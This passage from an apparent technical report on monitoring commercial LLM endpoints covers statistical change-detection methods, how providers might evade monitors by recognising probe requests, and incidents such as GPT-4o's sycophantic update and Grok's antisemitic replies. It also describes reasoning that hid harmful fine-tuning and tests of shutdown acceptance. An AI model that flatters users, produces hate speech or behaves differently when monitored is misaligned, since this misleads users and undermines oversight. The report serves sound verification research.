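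A 5% threshold is reasonable for a single audit but not for continuous monitoring. A verifier who ran an independent test every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changed. To reduce false alarms, the verifier can require a much larger difference or add up evidence over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its Stability Monitor compares each new set of answers with a baseline and declares a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. The latest answers then become the new baseline.

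### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which some APIs return with each answer for the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities returned with it.

These values fluctuate even if nobody has changed the model, because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages. In the controlled tests, each comparison used ten answers from before and ten from after. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over each set of ten. With m tokens in all, and averages a₁ to aₘ before and b₁ to bₘ after, the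 statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

If three tokens average −0.2, −2.1 and −3.0 before and −0.3, −1.9 and −3.3 after, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether 0.2 is larger than the usual fluctuation.

A prompt consisting of just the letter "x" can reveal a change made for a different purpose, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights and so shift its output even on unrelated prompts. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about 1%.

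To measure that accuracy, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The changes ranged from tiny to severe. The table compares log-probability tracking with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with model equality testing, which compares longer answers. AUC is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model yields a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, and guessing would score 0.5.

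| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage over the algebra questions is price. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that stopped after 40 days because running a benchmark on five models four times a day cost $5 a day. The token counts behind the table imply that, at GPT-4.1's prices, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour. At that rate, ten new answers take ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

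Log-probability tracking is also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6% and model equality testing required 50%. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less. In one model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion weights, so the accuracy figures may not apply to frontier models.

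### How often endpoints change

The same team monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Nobody outside the providers knew when changes happened, so the team set a strict rule for raising an alarm. Its program compared each run of 24 hourly answers with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

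This produced 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect more stability. The provider Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and xAI had 0.4. The strict rule probably missed small or gradual changes, so the true rate may be higher. But two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes is slightly lower.

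The team asked several providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected updates are therefore well supported but unconfirmed.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, this still allows a rate of up to

3 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43 changes per endpoint per year

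or about eight a year across all 19. Had these endpoints changed as often as the average, the chance of seeing nothing would have been only about 0.3%, so they probably were more stable. But the calculation assumes that endpoints change independently. Each was under observation for a little over four months, and if OpenAI changed software that all 19 share, all of them might shift at once. The study would then amount to four months of evidence, which is compatible with as many as eight such changes a year. The result also says nothing about Anthropic or Google, which were not among the ten providers.

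*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study, checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is a higher rate, about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5. The study used a different method and mostly cheap endpoints, so the higher rate does not show that changes became more frequent after 2025.

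At least one of the eight changes was disclosed. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. Two more alarms, on other hosts' endpoints, may reflect a similar replacement of DeepSeek V3 with V3.1. A monitor detects both announced and unannounced changes, so a verifier has to check each alarm against the provider's changelog before calling the update silent.

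### Methods that need only text

Many endpoints do not return log probabilities, so several groups have developed tests that use only the text of the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. They then compute

distance = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

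If the endpoint has not changed, new answers resemble old ones as much as the new ones resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32 to 16 bits per weight. Its poor AUC in the table above is consistent with this result, because many of the alterations there were far smaller.

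In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to compare 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven deviated. Each audit cost $1 or less. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the published weights as a different model would have been. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together and say that the company did not see the results before publication. A deviation from the published weights does not show that an endpoint changed over time, because the host may have served an altered version from the start.

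A rank-based test looks more like ordinary use. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the endpoint 100 prompts from real conversations, once each, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score how typical each answer is of that copy and rank the endpoint's answer against the copy's 100. If the two models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end indicates a difference.

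Providers may send only some requests to a substitute model, so the team averaged the test's detection probability over every possible share of substituted requests. This average, which has a maximum of about 1, was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions that disabled a model's safeguards, 0.39 to 0.64 for weights rounded to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for weights rounded to 8 bits. The test needs a local copy of the model, so an outsider cannot use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

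B3IT, the token-efficient method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs no such copy. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations decide which one the model returns, and even a slight change to the weights can make it return the same one every time.

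The program finds such prompts by trying random short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It sends each of these 50 times to record a baseline, then sends five of them three times per check. In the controlled tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks, while the next best text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. The team found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints, but it had excluded expensive endpoints, so the figure may not apply to flagship models.

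Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests per check, converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and compares them. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software or quantisation at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

The most recent of these tests relies on models giving some answers more often than others when asked to pick a number or colour at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five such questions to an endpoint, using 250 requests in all, and compared the answers with those from an endpoint they trusted. They tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and estimated that an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test usually detected when one model had been replaced by another, which is its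 purpose, but they did not examine whether it can detect a small update to the same model.

| Method | Requests per check | What it compares answers with | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Earlier answers | Needs log probabilities |
| Model equality testing | About 250 | Published weights or earlier answers | Misses small changes |
| Rank-based test | 100 | A local copy of the model | Open-weight models only |
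| B3IT | 15 | Earlier answers | Needs a temperature near zero |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Earlier answers | Slow to notice small changes |
| Random-choice questions | 250 | A trusted endpoint | Unproven on small updates |

### What an alarm means

An alarm means the endpoint's answers have probably changed, but none of these tests can reliably distinguish between new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Together AI's redirection in January replaced the whole model. A verifier who saw only the alarms could not have told which change called for a new safety evaluation.

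Some alarms come from trivial differences. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on one service every time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, and when they restored it, the detection rate fell to about 21%. Alarms can also be so frequent that a verifier would struggle to pick out a real update. In November 2025, almost every check of the Kimi K2 model on the host DeepInfra produced an alarm, while the same model on its developer's own endpoint was perfectly stable.

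The size of a difference between endpoints is only a rough guide to its importance. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their coding scores differed, and coding scores don't measure safety. A small edit that removes a refusal could matter far more than a switch to new processors that shifts every log probability a little.

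A deployed system can change without triggering an alarm. A classifier that blocks requests about weapons will presumably let the prompt "x" through both before and after the provider changes its threshold. If a router sends only difficult questions to another model, testing with "x" will not detect that either. A verifier who relies on these tests alone could miss the changes that undermine a claim about safeguards.

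One remedy is to add borderline requests that the classifier blocks about half the time, and to track the share it blocks. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 requests on each occasion, by the formula for comparing two versions. This costs more than requesting one token an hour but far less than a full evaluation. The verifier would need the provider's permission, or at least its tolerance, to send so many suspicious-looking requests.

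### Evasion, obstruction and coverage

A provider could try to hide a change by recognising the monitor's requests and continuing to answer them with the old model. A single "x" sent every hour is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such deception would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a large company from deceiving its customers, but a verifier checking treaty compliance can't assume it will. The rank-based test uses natural prompts, which are harder to recognise, but the team has not tried it against a provider that knows the method. To rule out this deception, a verifier would need some kind of proof of which model produced each answer.

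A provider can also obstruct monitoring without deceiving anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers accessed them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, but not through its own API. The reason is unknown. At the prices above, the longer answers would raise the annual cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is only a small obstacle.

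The withdrawal of features is more serious. Only 164 of 710 reachable OpenRouter endpoints (23%) returned log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature, so log-probability tracking cannot work on it and B3IT loses its main advantage. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this hid the first output token. For some of the most capable models, verifiers therefore have to use tests that need hundreds of requests and may miss small updates.

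None of these studies monitored consumer chat products, and monitoring an API does not detect changes to a product's own prompt. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's prompt. Even if log-probability tracking of Anthropic's API had been possible, it would not have revealed this change.

### Using cheap monitoring to schedule costly tests

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running a cheap monitor continuously and investigating further when it raises an alarm. The most thorough of the agent suites priced earlier, seven benchmarks with eight runs each, costs about $61,000 per version, or $732,000 a year if a verifier repeats it monthly. Running it only after an alarm would cost about $53,000 a year at an annual rate of 0.86 alarms, or $146,000 at the later study's rate of 2.4.

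Monitoring also limits how long a verifier unknowingly relies on an outdated result. Suppose an alarm comes one day after a change and a full evaluation takes another 28 days. The endpoint would then be running a verified version 93% of the time with 0.86 evenly spaced changes a year, and 81% of the time with 2.4. In the earlier example of random inspections, it took 45 days on average just to discover a change.

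These figures are for endpoints that seldom change. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias changed about every 41 days, and OpenAI announced the changes, so a monitor would not reduce the number of full tests or speed them up. Even at 0.86 changes per endpoint a year, the 189 endpoints in the field study would produce about 163 alarms a year, and a full 28-day evaluation after each would occupy more than twelve teams year-round.

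False alarms can cancel the savings. A daily test with a 5% threshold would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint, and running the $61,000 suite after each would cost $1.1 million, more than running it every month. A verifier can avoid most of this expense by repeating the cheap test before running the suite. If the two results are independent, both will be false alarms on 0.25% of days, or about once a year.

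After a confirmed alarm, a medium-sized test could establish whether the change affected behaviour that matters for safety. Kaplan's instrument, one template for such a test, contains 60 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model seeks extra resources or accepts being shut down, plus 35 harmful requests. Before comparing two versions, Kaplan compares two samples of the same version to measure how much they differ by chance. The test can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, and when it detects none, it gives an upper limit on the change it could have missed.

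The verifier has to collect the baseline answers in advance, because the old version may no longer be available after an alarm. It should also test the model with reasoning switched off, if the API allows this. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. The experiment covered only two small open models, one of which could reason, so it is uncertain how often reasoning would hide the effects of an ordinary update to a frontier model.

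## Updates that changed safety behaviour

Most changes that a monitor detects are probably harmless. Developers have published accounts of some harmful changes, giving the dates, the tests they had run and why those tests missed the problem. These accounts are the best evidence of how long a harmful change stays in service.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

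A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably encouraged flattery and weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Changes to memory and training data may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

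Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, informal trials by in-house experts and an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version. The automated results generally looked good, and those users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

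The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI's staff had recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback. They edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had it back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day. OpenAI therefore recognised the problem within three days of the start of the rollout and restored the old version for free users within five. A 28-day evaluation begun on 24 April would still have had more than three weeks to run.

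### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and in 2025 changes to its instructions caused several incidents. In February, it briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

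At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone bypassed xAI's review process and edited the prompt again. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain the behaviour, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company promised to publish its system prompts, as VentureBeat reported, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for incidents its automated systems missed.

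A worse incident followed at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when a change to the software around the bot added eleven obsolete instructions to its prompt and Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. Its staff removed instructions, compared the results and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One of them, a harmless-sounding instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, led the bot to repeat the hate speech in a thread.

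xAI said it normally tests each new language model, then tests the complete bot with its prompt and tools. It did not say whether it had run those tests on the July code change, which left the model alone.

Outsiders could follow xAI's deliberate prompt edits. On 8 July, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that xAI had given Grok a new prompt the day before, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested Grok as the prompt changed and found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. But the eleven obsolete lines came from separate code, so someone who read only the published prompt would presumably not have seen them.

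A week after the July incident, xAI had to correct another fault. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A system with a search tool can therefore start to misbehave even if its developer has changed nothing.

### Faults in serving Claude

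In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although its weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the software and settings used to serve the models.

The first began on 5 August, when the router sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after 30 days, and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

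The second fault came from an incorrect setting introduced on 25 August, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English speakers occasionally found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software occasionally discarded the most probable next token. Some calculations used 16 bits and others 32, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, and on 26 August 2025 they replaced it with what they thought was a proper fix. But the workaround had also hidden a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of ranking tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5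 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. None of these revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from ordinary complaints until late August, when it opened an investigation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

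The company described a loss of quality and published no safety measurements for the affected requests, so the episode is not evidence that Claude became more dangerous. But it shows how hard an intermittent fault is to detect. Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks on the right server and 50% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.3%, and a verifier would need about 140,000 trials before the change and as many after it to detect the difference reliably. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 16.4%, and about 440 trials before and 440 after are enough. On Amazon's Bedrock, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%, so a verifier who tested Sonnet 4 there would have had almost no chance of noticing the fault.

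### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. UK AISI tested one checkpoint before deployment and a newer one later, using tests that included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

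That looks like a doubling, but ten attempts are too few to establish one. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the nine successes at least as unevenly between the two checkpoints. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeed. In 105,840 of them, the successes split 4–5 or 5–4. All other splits are at least as uneven as the observed one, so

p = 1 − 105,840 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

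A difference this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so testing one checkpoint could take 4 billion.

AISI also tested both checkpoints on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, p is 0.21 for this network and about 0.07 for the two networks combined. The combined result suggests an improvement but is not significant at the usual 5% level.

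The earlier checkpoint solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but AISI published no comparable figure for the newer one. On a set of shorter tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. AISI does not specify which checkpoint it tested on these tasks, and a perfect score would leave no room for improvement.

Other tests also suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and places the early checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 and the newer one well ahead, although not every benchmark covers both. Epoch AI also found that some people who had called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results for the early checkpoint. Partners had been using the newer checkpoint since 7 April, so the first report understated what the released model could do. AISI corrected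 it only in May, after testing again.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code is the best documented of the developers' reports from 2026. Users began to complain in early March, but at first Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because internal tests had shown that this made the assistant slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened waits. The bug that made the assistant forgetful went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trial use by employees. It occurred only in sessions resumed after a break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but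 Opus 4.6 did not.

In the table below, detection means that the developer or tester recognised the problem, and repair means that a fix or withdrawal took effect.

| Change | Why tests did not prevent it | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No release test for sycophancy | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | 3 days | 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed review | Users and reporters | Hours | Hours |
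| Grok, July 2025 | xAI reported no test of the code change | xAI | Hours | 16 hours |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Tests too insensitive | Users | About 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude, stray characters | Tests too insensitive | Users | Up to 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude, token ranking | Tests too insensitive | Users | Up to 9 days | 9 days, or 17 for Opus 3 |
| Mythos Preview, new checkpoint | First test covered an earlier checkpoint | UK AISI | 3–8 weeks, to publication | Not a fault |
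| Claude Code, lower effort | Anthropic accepted the trade-off | Users | Soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Fault limited to resumed sessions | Users | Over a week | 15 days |
| Claude Code, word limits | First set of tests too narrow | Anthropic, in wider tests | Up to 4 days | 4 days |

The nine faults took a median of eight days to repair, and only two lasted longer than 28 days. A verifier who started a full evaluation on the day of each change would usually have finished after the developer had reversed it. An outsider who wants to warn users about such faults needs a test that takes hours or days.

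Access would have been just as serious an obstacle. The July fault affected Grok only on X, and the Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API. Mythos Preview was not on general sale. A foreign verifier with only ordinary API access could have observed the 2025 serving faults and perhaps the GPT-4o update, but none of the others.

### Whether small changes are safe to skip

OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Three lines of text caused Grok's worst incident, and two word limits lowered Claude Code's scores. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Experiments in which narrow training altered a model's behaviour broadly support this.

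Several of these changes were harmful only in combination. GPT-4o's new training signals had looked good individually, and the word limits hurt coding when combined with other prompt edits. A routine change in load distribution made a rare routing error common. A verifier who assesses each change separately can therefore miss such problems.

A short, broad test of the complete system after each change, compared with an older baseline as well as the previous version, would guard against many of these combinations with much less work than repeating a 28-day evaluation after every prompt edit. Anthropic found the effect of the word limits by running a broader set of existing tests and removing lines from the prompt one at a time.

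### Whether tests before release catch regressions

Developers' tests sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Most regressions that developers catch before release probably never become public, so published incidents make this testing look worse than it is.

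A developer may also find a regression and accept it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's safety report. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter on average, and the score on the hardest health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On OpenAI's test of mental health situations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

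The new Luna still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. It would therefore pass a test that required it to be at least as accurate as the August model, but fail the same test against the 7 October version. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a small loss each time, the losses can add up to a large one, so a verifier should also compare each version with a fixed reference. OpenAI did at least publish the comparison, whereas its release notes for the 2025 update gave too little detail about what had changed.

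The failures in the table had different causes, and more testing of the same kind would not have prevented all of them. OpenAI needed a new test for sycophancy and has since added one to its release process. Anthropic needed more sensitive tests and, after the 2025 faults, promised to run them continuously on its live systems. After the later problems with Claude Code, it also promised to have more staff use the exact public version. In the Grok incident in May, no test would have helped unless xAI also stopped people from bypassing review.

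### Whether users notice first

Users noticed the serving faults and the first two Claude Code problems before Anthropic confirmed them. A senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Specific reports helped Anthropic find the causes, but in both years the company at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

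Complaints are an unreliable sign of danger because users also object to changes that work as intended. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research which found that some users of AI companions grieve when the company updates the companion's personality. A verifier who retested after every wave of complaints would run many unnecessary tests.

Users are also less likely to report a fault that they enjoy or benefit from. Those who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's experts already had doubts. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, and someone in that position may be pleased with the answer. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is unlikely to complain when a model becomes more willing or able to provide it. A formal test, not user feedback, suggested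 that the newer Mythos Preview was better at hacking. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of safety when the concern is dangerous capabilities or weakened safeguards.

### Harmless updates and unnoticed failures

Published incidents cannot show what share of updates are harmful, because developers seldom describe the harmless ones. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the others were harmless, the observed share is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 72%. This estimate also assumes that someone would have noticed a fault in the other four.

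The repair times in the table have a similar bias because they include only faults that someone eventually found. Undiscovered faults may still be present in deployed models.

Nobody outside the companies has a complete list of updates, so outsiders cannot test a random sample to estimate what share are harmful. Such a sample would include updates that nobody has complained about. If 50 randomly chosen updates all passed, the upper bound on the harmful share would be about 6% by the rule of three, provided that the test could detect the harm in question.

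## Testing only what changed between two versions

If most updates are harmless, a verifier who repeats a 28-day evaluation after every one spends most of that time confirming old results. Incremental reverification means testing only what a change could have affected and reusing earlier evidence for the rest. Software engineers similarly rerun only the tests that depend on the code they have edited. They can trace those dependencies, but nobody can reliably trace which behaviors an update to a language model affects, because further training typically alters all of the model's weights.

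The argument for carrying old evidence over to a new version has three premises:

1. The verifier knows what changed.
2. The claimed property does not depend on what changed.
3. If it does depend on it after all, one of the verifier's tests will show this.

OpenAI said that it had made GPT-5.2 faster without changing the weights. This statement supplied the first premise and made the second plausible, but establishing the third would have required comparing the model's answers before and after the speedup.

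### How much time this can save

Let d be the time needed to compare the two versions, s the time for targeted tests, F the time for a full evaluation, and q the chance that the first two steps reveal a reason to run the full evaluation anyway. The expected time is

T = d + s + qF

As an illustration with assumed values, let the comparison take 2 days, the targeted tests 5 and the full evaluation 28, and let one update in five need the full evaluation:

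T = 2 + 5 + 0.2 × 28 = 12.6 days

That is less than half of 28 days. The saving vanishes when T equals F, at

q = 1 − (d + s) / F = 1 − 7/28 = 0.75

If more than three updates in four lead to a full evaluation, the verifier should start with it.

For a model that changes every 21 days, utilisation falls from 1.33 to 0.6. Four versions in five get a result after a week and are verified for the remaining two weeks, so coverage rises from zero to 53%. The fifth would get its result after 35 days, two weeks after it had been replaced. The versions that most need a full evaluation therefore wait a week longer for it than they would without the comparison. A verifier with enough staff can avoid this delay by starting the comparison and the full evaluation together, and stopping the full evaluation if the comparison finds nothing.

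The value of q depends on how accurate the comparison is. Suppose 5% of updates affect the claim, and the first two steps catch 80% of these but also flag 17% of the harmless ones. Then q is about 0.2, and harmless updates trigger four out of five full evaluations. Halving q would save 2.8 days per update, more than making the comparison instant would. Of the updates that pass, 1.25% still affect the claim. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten successive passed updates affects the claim is about 12%, so the verifier still needs to run a full evaluation occasionally, even if the comparisons flag nothing.

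### Comparing answers

A monitor's alarm indicates only that an endpoint has changed. Model diffing, the comparison step in this scheme, is meant to identify how it changed. The methods differ mainly in how much access they need, and those that need the least use only the two versions' answers.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods for finding differences between model versions, using answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence such as "version A uses more tables". In the second, a separate model processes both sets of answers, and a program called a sparse autoencoder breaks down that model's internal activations into thousands of features,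 each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing. The method then picks out the features that are active more often for one version's answers than for the other's.

The team then tried each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. It measured how often the behaviour appeared at all and, when it did, how often the description pointed to the right version. Two of the three comparisons involved changes that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning:

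- They used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had been trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the first method found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.
- They also used a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, trained to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method discovered this. Both reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. One reported side effect, a rise in factual errors, pointed to the wrong version in 28% of the cases where it applied.

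The model's assumption about the user never appeared explicitly in its answers, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it.

The third comparison tested a natural change, between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change matters much for safety, and nobody outside Google knows what else changed, so the experiment can't show what the methods missed. Kempf and colleagues do not consider either method ready to serve as an audit on its own.

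In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) limit false findings more strictly. They group prompts by topic and show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from each group, and the model proposes one difference per group. Another language model then uses this description to guess which version wrote each of a set of new answers. They keep the description only if the guesses pass a statistical test, adjusted so that about 5% of the reported differences should be false.

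In their first experiment, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas by adding an instruction, which is similar to a provider editing a system prompt. They ran the comparison four times for each persona, using prompts written for the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

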